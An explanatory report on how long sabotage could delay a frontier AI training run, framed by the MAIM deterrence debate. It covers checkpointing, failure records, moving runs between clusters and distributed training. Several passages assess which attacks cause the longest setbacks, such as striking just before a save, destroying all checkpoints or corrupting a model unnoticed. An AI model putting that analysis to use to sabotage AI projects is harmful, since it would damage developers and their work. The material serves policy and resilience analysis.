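# How long sabotage could delay a frontier AI training run

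## Training runs, sabotage and the two meanings of delay

A frontier AI training run is the long computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its day. It uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Some strategists have proposed that states could deter one another from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. How well such a threat works depends on how long an attack would delay the developer, because a government bent on winning the race might change its plans if it faced a three-year delay but would hardly be troubled by losing an afternoon.

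### How a run works

Developers train a frontier model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, code and other data. Its weights start as random numbers. At each step, the chips process a batch of examples, measure the error in the model's predictions, calculate how to change each weight to reduce that error, and adjust all the weights slightly. A large run repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times or more. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps must happen in order, and an interruption at any point delays every later step.

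Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematical problems or programming jobs, and a checking program or another model scores the attempts. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the computing power in this stage goes into generating the attempts, and separate groups of chips can share that work fairly easily. A developer can also apply fresh rounds of reinforcement learning to the same pretrained model, so several successive releases may come from one pretraining run, and models can keep improving while pretraining is halted.

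The chips are accelerators, which are built for AI computation. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A cluster is a large group of accelerators connected by a fast network to work on a single job. During pretraining, each chip handles part of the model or part of the batch, and the chips exchange results at every step, so one faulty chip can stall thousands of working ones. A frontier cluster also needs a building, a cooling plant and an electricity supply that can run to hundreds of megawatts, all of which take time to replace.

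Faults are routine on machines of this size, so the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's full state from which training can resume. A checkpoint holds the weights, the running statistics the training algorithm keeps for each weight, and a record of how far the run has got through its data. For a model with a trillion weights, a checkpoint takes up somewhat more than ten terabytes, which fits on a handful of ordinary hard drives. The results of months of computation on billions of dollars' worth of equipment are therefore easy to copy, and a careful developer can keep them in several places.

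A run is only one part of an AI project, which includes everything a developer uses to advance its models: staff, code, experiments, computers and a series of training runs. When a run stops, most of the project can continue. Researchers can still test ideas in small experiments on other machines, existing models can still write code, and builders can still fit out the next data centre. Developers learn what worked even from an abandoned run, so they can start the second attempt with a better training recipe.

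### The proposal to deter by sabotage

The best-known version of the deterrence proposal comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction.

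Their argument starts with a state watching a rival race ahead. A rival that builds superintelligence may gain power over every other state if it keeps control of it, and endangers everyone if it loses control. Either way, the watching state has reason to stop the project before it succeeds, so any aggressive bid for AI dominance should prompt preventive sabotage. The racing state can work this out too, and the expectation of sabotage should discourage it from making the bid.

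Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange the possible responses as a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, in which states spy on rival projects to learn how far they have got. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade training so that the finished model performs poorly, much as the Stuxnet worm quietly damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The third is open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and the fourth is kinetic strikes, meaning physical attacks, for example with missiles or drones. The top rung is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

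Hendrycks and colleagues hold that sabotaging a destabilising AI project is relatively easy, so easy that MAIM already describes the AI powers' current position. This requires both that a capable state could interrupt the work and that the interruption would set the project back long enough to matter. The first claim is quite believable, because a large data centre is a fixed, conspicuous building full of delicate equipment. The second needs its own evidence, which the nuclear analogy doesn't provide. A state that starts a nuclear war stands to lose its cities, whereas one that races to superintelligence under MAIM stands to lose mainly the project itself, at least on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, and loses little if it can rebuild quickly.

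Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, give time a larger role in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They describe a "Threat of Sabotage" regime in which states could escalate from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. They argue that the regime can hold only if states are able to detect and respond to a dangerous project within its breakout time, the time a country would need to advance in secret beyond the permitted level of AI. Security at the leading projects must also be tight enough to keep the technology from terrorists and other non-state groups but loose enough for rival governments to see in and interfere. They are unsure whether the regime would be stable, and they list as an open research question how long a country would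 take to make its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a particular level of capability.

Critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, have raised other doubts, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer some of them in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The idea has also moved into more ordinary policy advice. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, advises American policymakers to run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its author, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official now at CNAS, defines AGI as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks.

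Press coverage made the recommendation sound more warlike. Wilkins (2026) ran under the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, but the article also quotes Stokes on quieter means. A state that had fallen behind could try physical infiltration or cyberattacks, and cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The recommendation is for an exercise, and anyone who ran one would have to estimate how long each option would delay the Chinese project.

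### Nominal downtime and effective delay

"How long" has two meanings here. Nominal downtime is how long the attacked run or site stays out of use. Effective delay is T₁ − T₀, where T₀ is the date the project would have reached a given capability without the attack and T₁ is the date it actually reaches it, whatever happens to any particular machine.

Suppose a developer plans to train model A from January to the end of March, and a stronger successor, model B, from July to the end of September on a new cluster. In February an attack stops the first run for six weeks, so model A is finished in the middle of May. Researchers keep preparing B on other machines, the new cluster opens on time, and B starts and finishes on schedule. The nominal downtime is six weeks. The effective delay is also six weeks for an ability that A would have been the first to show, but zero for an ability that only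 B has.

The delay to B is zero only because B does not need A. If the developer had counted on A to write code or produce training data for B, B would have been delayed by part of the six weeks. B would also have been delayed if both models needed the same cluster and the plan left less than six weeks between their training runs.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recently imposed a similar delay on itself. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which chief executive Dario Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks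 it is much less substantial. His *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model the pause, with research continuing, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. They can both be right, because Amodei was comparing the pause with the gaps between competitors, while Lifland was estimating how much later a capability would arrive.

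This delay was milder than sabotage, because Anthropic chose the timing and nobody had damaged its chips or files. But the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to projects that include alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. That slowed the project in a way that a count of idle weeks on a cluster doesn't measure.

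Small delays can also add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to study a rule requiring developers to wait before using each new frontier model in their own research. The total delay exceeds 60 days because the wait recurs with every new model. Delays from repeated sabotage might accumulate similarly, as long as the attacker could keep getting in.

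### What an attack can destroy

Recovery time depends first of all on what the developer has lost. Six kinds of loss matter, and they leave very different things standing.

| Loss | What the developer still has | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| An interrupted job | The cluster and a recent checkpoint | Fixing or bypassing the fault, then restarting |
| Lost checkpoints | The cluster, the code and the data | Going back to an older copy, or to the beginning, and repeating the work |
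| A spoiled model | The cluster, and checkpoints of doubtful quality | Noticing the problem, finding the last sound checkpoint and retraining from there |
| Destroyed chips | The building, its power supply and any copies held elsewhere | New accelerators, or space on another cluster |
| A destroyed site | Staff, other sites and any copies held elsewhere | New buildings, electrical equipment, cooling and chips, or space on another cluster |
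| A damaged supply chain | The clusters already running | Repairing or replacing the factories that make chips and their components |

The gap between the two measures of delay differs from row to row. A spoiled model may involve no downtime because the cluster keeps running normally, yet the developer can lose all the time between the first interference and its discovery. Damage to the supply chain also leaves the current run unaffected, but it delays later runs that depended on new chips. When a site is destroyed, downtime can instead overstate the project's delay. The building may stay out of use for years while the project resumes much sooner on machines elsewhere, if it has them and if someone kept a copy of the checkpoint away from the site.

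One attack can cause several of these losses together. A strike that wrecks a data centre also destroys the chips and any checkpoint stored only there. A cyberattack may only interrupt a job briefly, or it may also destroy the stored checkpoints and force the developer to repeat months of work.

Estimates of how long sabotage would delay a training run range from hours to years, largely because they refer to different losses. An engineer who expects training to resume the same day is usually thinking of a stopped job with its checkpoints intact, while an analyst who speaks of years is thinking of a ruined site or ruined chip factories. Both can be correct, but calculating the effective delay also requires knowing what the rest of the project was doing in the meantime.

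## How training runs recover from failures

An interrupted job is the mildest loss a saboteur can cause, and engineers understand interruptions well because they happen all the time without sabotage. Published runs on thousands of chips have stopped from twice a day to several times an hour because memory or network cables failed, software crashed, or somebody changed the code. Developers have worked hard on restarting stalled clusters, and their records are the best guide to how long an attack that breaks nothing would delay a run.

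### From failure to restart

Recovery starts with detecting the failure. When one machine fails during pretraining and the others stall, the communication software may take ten minutes or more to report an error. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster system, ByteRobust, used by the company behind TikTok. It checks the network every 30 seconds and the GPUs every 10 seconds, and it detects a crash in the core of the operating system within about 2 seconds.

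The faulty machine may be one among thousands, but an error message often identifies it. If the run has simply frozen, ByteDance's ByteRobust system compares what every process was doing when the run stopped. Healthy machines mostly show the same pattern, so the system removes the whole group of machines that contains the exceptions. In a run on 9,600 GPUs, such a group has eight machines, of which usually only one or two are faulty. ByteDance accepts this because idling six or seven good machines wastes far less computing time than keeping all 1,200 waiting for an exact diagnosis. Meta's engineers tested their own search tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures. It identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the rest to a few candidates (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*).

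A spare machine then takes over. ByteDance keeps a few standbys that have already passed their self-tests and loaded the software, including four for a job on 1,024 machines. Google builds spares into the cluster. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* that its 2025 system, Ironwood, links 9,216 chips in blocks of 64 through optical switches, which can connect a spare block in place of a broken one. Running four jobs of 2,048 chips each leaves 16 blocks spare. A developer without standbys has to wait for the scheduler to assign new machines. At Meta, stopping a very large job and requesting machines again could take up to five minutes.

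Next, the software reconnects the chips and loads the latest checkpoint. Reconnecting gets slower as clusters grow. At Meta, it took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can also take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to prepare data and compile code again. ByteRobust saves some time by keeping recent checkpoints in the memory and on the disks of other machines in the cluster, so it doesn't have to fetch terabytes from remote storage.

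Last, the run repeats the work it had done since that checkpoint, which can take longer than loading the checkpoint. *Leto* (2026) describes an 88-second recovery made up of 35 seconds of loading and 53 seconds of repeated work.

Reinforcement learning recovers from failures more easily. The machines that generate attempts hold nothing unique, so a replacement only has to load the current weights. This should take less than a minute, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook. The machines that update the weights still need a checkpoint. RobustRL, the system described in *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025), handles each kind of machine separately and preserves the progress of attempts already under way.

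### How often to save

If a developer seldom saves checkpoints, each failure means repeating a lot of work, but saving constantly wastes time. J. W. Young worked out the best interval between saves in 1974, and J. T. Daly later refined his result. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation.

Let s be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, τ the interval between checkpoints, r the time to restart, and M the mean time between failures. Between two failures the run saves about M/τ times, at a total cost of sM/τ. A failure destroys on average half an interval of work, τ/2. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that this average holds whatever statistical pattern the failures follow. The restart then costs r. Adding the three and dividing by M gives the share of time lost:

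share lost = s/τ + τ/(2M) + r/M

Only the first two terms depend on the interval. The first shrinks as τ grows while the second rises, and their sum is smallest where they are equal. Setting s/τ equal to τ/(2M) and solving for τ gives the Young–Daly rule:

τ = √(2sM)

Suppose saving takes 1 minute, restarting takes 5, and the run fails every 180 minutes. The best interval between saves is √360, or about 19 minutes, and the run loses about 13% of its time. The table adds two cases in which the run fails six times as often.

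| Time between failures | Save time | Restart time | Best interval | Lost to saving and repeated work | Lost to restarts | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 19 minutes | 10.5% | 2.8% | 13.3% |
| 30 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 25.8% | 16.7% | 42.5% |
| 30 minutes | 5 seconds | 1 minute | 2.2 minutes | 7.5% | 3.3% | 10.8% |

The rule is an approximation. According to *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013), it is valid only when saving and restarting take little time compared with the time between failures, and the middle row only marginally meets that condition. Saxena and colleagues also give a formula that counts restarts and repeated work as extra elapsed time. With the same inputs, it gives a loss of about a third. Under both formulas, the loss in the middle row is serious, and the faster saves and restarts in the bottom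 row reduce it to a manageable level.

Here s is only the time that saving delays training. Software that copies the checkpoint in the background can make s very small. ByteRobust saves after every step and slows training by less than 1%.

A saboteur who can only cause ordinary stops would find it hard to delay a run much. An attack just before a save would destroy a whole interval of work, 19 minutes in the first case, instead of half of one. With the save and restart times in the bottom row, an attacker would have to stop the run every few minutes to halve its progress, and keep doing so without being caught.

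### What the records show

The best-known record comes from Meta's Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 GPUs, or one every 2 hours and 47 minutes on average. Engineers had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to the settings. About 78% of the other 419 came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty GPUs caused 148, faults in their high-bandwidth memory caused 72, and network switches and cables caused 35. Software bugs caused another 54. Even so, the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and staff had to do significant manual work to keep it going only three times.

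Meta had unexpected failures about every three hours, as in the first row of the table, but lost less than the 13% calculated there. Its engineers had worked to shorten both startup and saving.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers a longer period and a greater variety of jobs, with 11 months of data from 4 million jobs on two Meta research clusters. On the larger cluster, the failure rate varied between roughly 2.5 and 17.5 failures per thousand machine-days as driver bugs and bad network links came and went. A few bad machines caused many of the failures, and finding and removing 40 of them cut the share of large jobs that failed from 14% to 4%. From the overall failure rate, Kokolis and colleagues projected a failure every 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes for one on 131,072.

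Those two studies are now dated, and several developers have released newer records. ByteDance has published figures for two production runs, one of them for a sparse model, which uses only part of its weights for each piece of text. Google describes its run in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), and Salpekar and colleagues report on a recurring Meta job. The most recent account is *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection.

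| Run | Accelerators | Period | Interruptions | Effective training time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 54 days | 466 | Over 90% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | Three months | 175 | Up to 97% | Wan and colleagues |
| ByteDance, sparse model | 9,600 | One month | 125 | Somewhat lower | Wan and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 | Not published | Several an hour | 93.4% | *Gemini 2.5* |
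| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | Recurring | About 9 a day | 95–97% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Beam | 6,144 | 21.9 days | 103 | 77.0% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

Developers measure effective time in different ways. Google's 93.4% is the share of time its chips spent computing, but about 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats, mostly after engineers had stepped in to debug the model. Excluding the repeats leaves about 89%.

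The causes of interruptions have shifted since Llama 3. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, hardware again accounted for 78% of interruptions, but the share from faulty GPU processors had fallen to 7.4% because engineers had learnt to spot and remove them. Memory was now the largest cause at 22.9%, followed by faults in the links between components inside each server at 18%. In ByteDance's sparse run, 31 of the 125 incidents were deliberate restarts to change code or data. Failures there are so frequent that engineers hold non-urgent code changes until the next one, for up to a day.

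Typical restarts account for little of the lost time. The median recovery in the Beam run took 9.7 minutes, so 103 recoveries of that length would take less than 17 hours, about 3% of the run. Most of the missing 23% must have come from a minority of long stops or from other inefficiencies. Effective time rose to 92.3% after fixes. Google had a similar but milder problem, with rare failures of automatic recovery accounting for about half of the time its chips spent not computing.

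Faults with unknown causes take the longest to fix. ByteDance took 93 seconds on average to recover from a common type of GPU error, but 71 minutes, and up to two hours, when the model's numbers turned into meaningless values. At Meta, seven servers caused 37 numerical interruptions, a category that includes silent data corruption. Finding the causes took from several hours to several days.

Recovery speed also depends on who runs the cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) found that median downtime on a cluster of just 504 GPUs was 1.9 hours when software handled the restart and 3.3 hours when people did. Leading developers recover in minutes because they have built the tools to do it, and a newcomer with the same chips might take longer.

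### Clusters of 100,000 chips and more

If each chip fails at a fixed rate, a cluster with ten times as many chips has ten times as many failures. Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at about 18 minutes for a Meta cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Restarting the whole cluster took up to 10 minutes, even after a good deal of engineering. A 10-minute restart left 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%, which they call unacceptable.

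One way to avoid restarting the whole run after a failure is to divide the cluster into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs, each with a complete copy of the model. The replicas work on different data and combine their results at each step. When a GPU fails, only its own replica stops, and the other 11 keep training. Once repaired, the replica copies the current weights from a healthy one and rejoins.

In a test on 98,000 GPUs spread over four buildings, losing and restoring a replica stopped the whole run for about 3 minutes in total. Full repair still takes about 10 minutes, so each 18-minute cycle consists of 3 minutes at a standstill, 7 at eleven-twelfths of full speed and 8 at full speed. Effective training time rises to 80%. This evidence comes from one short test, because nobody can tie up that many GPUs for long just to study failures. A software bug and a device for smoothing power use caused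 90 seconds of the stoppage, and the engineers say they can now deal with both. In longer experiments on 256 GPUs, repeatedly removing replicas did no lasting harm to the model.

Google had already adopted a similar method for Gemini 2.5. When part of the cluster fails, the run continues on the rest at about 97% of full speed. Each interruption delays the run by tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines used to take ten minutes or more.

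Larger clusters exist so far mainly in simulations. *SPARe* (2026) projects a failure every 5 minutes on 600,000 GPUs. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates up to 2.4 million chips. It assumes that each chip fails once a year, more than three times as often as Meta's 18-minute figure implies, so the largest cluster has a failure every 13 seconds. In the simulations, conventional training, in which all the chips stop when one fails, did useful work 72% of the time on 150,000 chips and 18% on 2.4 million. Splitting the cluster into 16 groups that train semi-independently and periodically merge their results raised those figures to 99% and 86%. The paper's real training runs used only thousands of chips, so these percentages are predictions about hardware reliability, but the method did produce models about as good as conventional ones.

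Developers could not train on such clusters without these methods. The methods also mean that an attacker who can disable only a few machines at a time achieves very little, because the run already tolerates failures of that size every few minutes.

### When every machine stops at once

Most of this equipment and software is designed for failures that happen one at a time. ByteDance calculates how many standbys it needs from the failure rate of single machines, treating failures as independent, and Wan and colleagues note that several machines very rarely fail together. An attacker could make them fail together, for instance by cutting the power to the site. Four standbys would not help then, and the power cut would also erase any checkpoints held in the memory of neighbouring machines.

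Even if all 100,000 GPUs stopped at once, the run might lose less than an hour beyond the outage itself, provided nothing had broken. Meta's system writes a full checkpoint to remote permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, so the run would lose at most that much work. Restarting would take about 10 minutes more once power and network were back.

Deciding that it is safe to restart could take much longer. After a break-in, engineers have to find out how the intruder got in, shut off the access and confirm that the code and checkpoints are sound. This is more like diagnosing the numerical faults that occupied Meta's staff for hours or days than replacing a dead GPU, with the added difficulty that the intruder may be trying to stay hidden. A well-prepared developer could probably do it in hours to a few days, but that is a guess, because the records above cover only accidents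 and routine maintenance.

### Losing every checkpoint

The worst case short of physical damage is that the developer loses every usable checkpoint and has to start again. Repeating the lost training can't take longer than it did the first time, provided the same cluster is available. If an attacker destroys every usable checkpoint on the twentieth day of a run, the developer loses twenty days of training. An attack at a random moment would set the run back by half its length on average, and one just before the end would set it back by nearly its full length.

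The length of current runs therefore limits how much training time sabotage could erase. Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days, and its main stage of reinforcement learning took another four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs. ByteDance's runs lasted one month and three months. Based on these published figures, the maximum loss for a single stage of training is between three weeks and three months. If attackers destroyed both the finished pretrained model and the checkpoints from reinforcement learning, the maximum loss would be the sum of the stages, which is at least seven weeks for Beam.

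The second attempt should also be faster. ByteDance's engineers improved their code during the two runs, and by the end the chips were doing useful calculations 25% faster than at the start in one run and 58% faster in the other. A repeat would begin with the improved code. It could also skip some debugging of the kind that made Google's engineers redo parts of the Gemini 2.5 run.

The chance of such a total loss depends on where the copies are stored. ByteRobust stores each checkpoint on the machine that made it and on another machine outside that machine's working group, so a backup survives even when the system removes a whole group. This protects well against hardware faults, but all the copies are in one cluster, where a single intruder with enough access might reach them. Meta's research clusters keep checkpoints in storage separate from the job, and its 100,000-GPU system also writes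 to remote storage.

Recovery also depends on how far back the saved checkpoints go. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends saving every 5 to 10 minutes, keeping the last three checkpoints and deleting the rest automatically. Three checkpoints at that spacing go back half an hour at most. That is plenty after a crash, but if someone had been tampering with the run for a week, all three would be suspect. Saxena and colleagues also recommend keeping more than one checkpoint, because an error that comes to light during a save can corrupt the newest one. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the developers of an open model with 65 billion weights saved 360 checkpoints over the course of the run, which gave them many earlier points to fall back on.

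To force a complete restart, an attacker would have to destroy the checkpoints in the cluster, those in separate storage and any older ones the developer had kept, or make the developer distrust any that survived. A weekly copy on drives with no network connection would survive an attack that came only through the network. If that copy was uncorrupted, the developer would lose at most about a week of training.

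## Moving a run to surviving computers

To resume from a checkpoint after an attack destroys a whole site, the developer has to find room for the run on existing accelerators elsewhere. The leading developers have plenty of them, so how quickly they recover depends mostly on what they are using those chips for at the time and whether the run's software works on them.

### How much one site holds

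Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates how much computing power five leading developers use in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It counts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would match a set of chips in peak speed. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX) about 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain, especially DeepMind's, which ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

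SpaceXAI's compute was the most concentrated. Two data centres in the same city held around 550,000 H100-equivalents, roughly nine-tenths of its total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic's largest campus held 470,000, about 39% of the compute it used, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI's compute was more dispersed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the campus that should house its largest cluster at 255,000, about 15% of its total. That campus had grown to just over a million by November 2026, but its share will still be about 15% if OpenAI's whole fleet also quadruples during 2026, as outside forecasts imply.

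A site's share of a developer's chips understates how much losing that site could disrupt a particular training run. Conventional pretraining works best when all the chips are close together, so a frontier run is likely to be on one of the developer's biggest clusters. If OpenAI lost 15% of its chips, those could include every chip that was training its next model.

### Where replacement chips come from

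The quickest way to replace lost computers is to take them from the developer's own research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only 9.6% went on the final runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of a year's spending, and a big run uses a larger share of the developer's computers while it lasts. Even so, cancelling experiments can free many chips that the developer's own staff control and that already run its training code. Doing so sets back the next model, because the experiments were part of preparing it.

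The developer could next turn to the computers that serve its customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and development and serving customers. Anthropic already moves chips between the two every day. Semafor reports that most of its Amazon-made Trainium 2 chips, a million of them across three American states, answer users' requests, but that some switch to training in the evening and pause those runs when daytime demand returns. Chips used for serving are especially well suited to reinforcement learning, because generating attempts at a task is much the same work as answering a customer.

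They aren't spare, though. Anthropic planned for usage to grow tenfold in 2026, but in the first quarter it grew at an annual rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The company had to limit what customers could use. A developer that takes chips from paying customers loses revenue it needs for its computing bills, and it may lose the customers too. It also can't take all of the chips, because cloud companies run some of the serving on their own platforms, and the developer may have no power to reassign those machines. Epoch AI estimates that this portion was roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. The computing power Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models may have been as much as a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet, and the 1.74 million figure probably leaves it out.

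Epoch AI found that a customer can rent hundreds or a few thousand GPUs within hours or days, while buying tens of thousands of new ones takes about half a year. The best precedent for quickly renting a frontier-scale cluster is from May 2026, when Anthropic rented all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center. Anthropic announced on 6 May that it would have access to more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month", and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* assumes that Anthropic was using them by 1 June. The price was up to $15 billion a year, which also covered part of a second data center.

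That precedent is encouraging for a sabotaged developer, with some reservations. The four weeks don't include the negotiations before the announcement. SpaceXAI was willing to rent out its GPUs because it could carry on at its other site, and a rival might be less willing after an attack that had made every surviving chip more valuable. Anthropic wanted the GPUs to serve its subscribers, so the deal doesn't show that a frontier pretraining run can start on a rented cluster within a month. A rented cluster could still help a run indirectly by freeing other chips for training.

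Epoch AI estimates that around 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, of which the five leading developers used about 6 million. Replacing 40% of OpenAI's fleet would take about 700,000, or 7% of the remaining 10 million. But other people are using those chips, which are spread across many countries and clusters of all sizes, and demand had already pushed up the price of a GPU-hour by about 30% in 2026. A government could order domestic cloud companies to hand over capacity. That would determine which users lose their chips, but the chips would still be just as far apart.

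### Getting the job to run there

Copying the checkpoint is the easiest part of moving a run. A model with a trillion weights has a checkpoint of roughly ten terabytes, which takes between 4½ and 11 hours to copy at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and about 13 minutes at 100 gigabits per second. The training data may be larger. Twenty trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, occupy 80 terabytes at four bytes each, and images and video add more. But training can restart once the first portion of the data arrives, and a careful developer would already have copies at its other sites.

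The new cluster will probably be a different size, so the software has to divide the model again to fit the number of chips and the memory on each. With fewer chips, the developer can keep the same number of examples in each step's batch and accept slower steps, or shrink the batch. Models seem to tolerate a changing batch size quite well. For *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's researchers trained a model with 5 billion weights while simulating failures so frequent that the cluster did only 58% of its potential work. The batch shrank whenever simulated chips dropped out, yet the model averaged 69.7 on a set of text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 without failures.

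Changing the type of chip is harder. Any accelerator with enough memory can hold the weights, but the code is less portable. Engineers write low-level routines to get the best performance from a particular chip, and they divide the model among chips to suit a particular network. Moving a run from Nvidia GPUs to TPUs or Trainium requires new routines and a new way of dividing the model. Engineers then have to check that small differences in how the new chips round numbers don't disrupt the training.

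A developer that has already adapted its training code to other chips is much better placed to move a run. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which is presumably why it could use a data center full of Nvidia GPUs at short notice. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium 2 made up about half of Anthropic's computing capacity, measured by power, at the end of 2025. OpenAI relied predominantly on Nvidia at that time, so it would have had a wide choice of other Nvidia clusters but little use for a data center full of TPUs. Developers don't publish how long a port takes, but moving a frontier run to an unfamiliar chip could plausibly take several months, and finishing within weeks would be quick.

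### Training across several sites

If no surviving cluster is big enough, the developer can try to join several. The difficulty is the amount of data they must exchange. In conventional training, the sites have to average their proposed changes to every weight at each step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per number, each site must send 2 terabytes per step. Sending that much in a 20-second step requires a connection of 800 gigabits per second. At 5 gigabits per second, the transfer would take 53 minutes, and the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

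A family of methods called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces the traffic by letting the sites work alone for longer. Write θ for the weights that all M sites share at the start, and θₘ for the weights at site m after H steps of training on its own data. Each site then sends the difference, and the system takes the average:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

It uses Δ as the direction of one large step, applies that step to θ with some momentum from earlier steps, and sends the updated θ back to every site. Total traffic falls by a factor of H. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times, so traffic is steady instead of arriving in bursts. With an exchange every 24 steps, the trillion-weight model needs about 33 gigabits per second instead of 800.

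Those versions still made every site wait for the slowest. Decoupled DiLoCo, the semi-independent method that Google simulated on up to 2.4 million chips, removes that wait. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups of chips are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and gives a missing group a weight of zero. A group that returns catches up by copying from another, as Meta's replicas do. If an attack destroyed one of four equal sites, the other three would keep training at three-quarters of the original speed, without a restart. The central program runs on ordinary processors and needs far less hardware than the training groups, but the developer would have to keep copies of its state in more than one place.

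Google used the method described in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The run finished more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed over the same links. In a separate simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

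Decoupled training seems to reduce model quality only slightly. Models that Google trained this way averaged 64.1% on its benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. In the experiments with the 5-billion-weight model and no failures, the decoupled model scored 0.3 points lower on text and 0.1 points higher on images. The researchers attributed differences of this size to noise.

The researchers also tested adding chips at distant locations partway through training, which is close to what a developer piecing together a new cluster would need to do. A small model started on four groups of chips, and up to twelve more groups joined and left during training. With all twelve, the decoupled run finished in 62% of the original time, almost exactly the time expected if every added chip worked at full efficiency, while conventional training took 80%. When the number of groups only doubled,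 conventional training was no faster, because moving data over the longer distances used up all the time that the extra chips saved.

Mixing generations of TPU also worked, although the slowest groups ran 18% behind the fastest. The central program had to pause briefly before each merge to wait for slower groups. Without that pause, the average score on image tasks fell from about 37 to 26.

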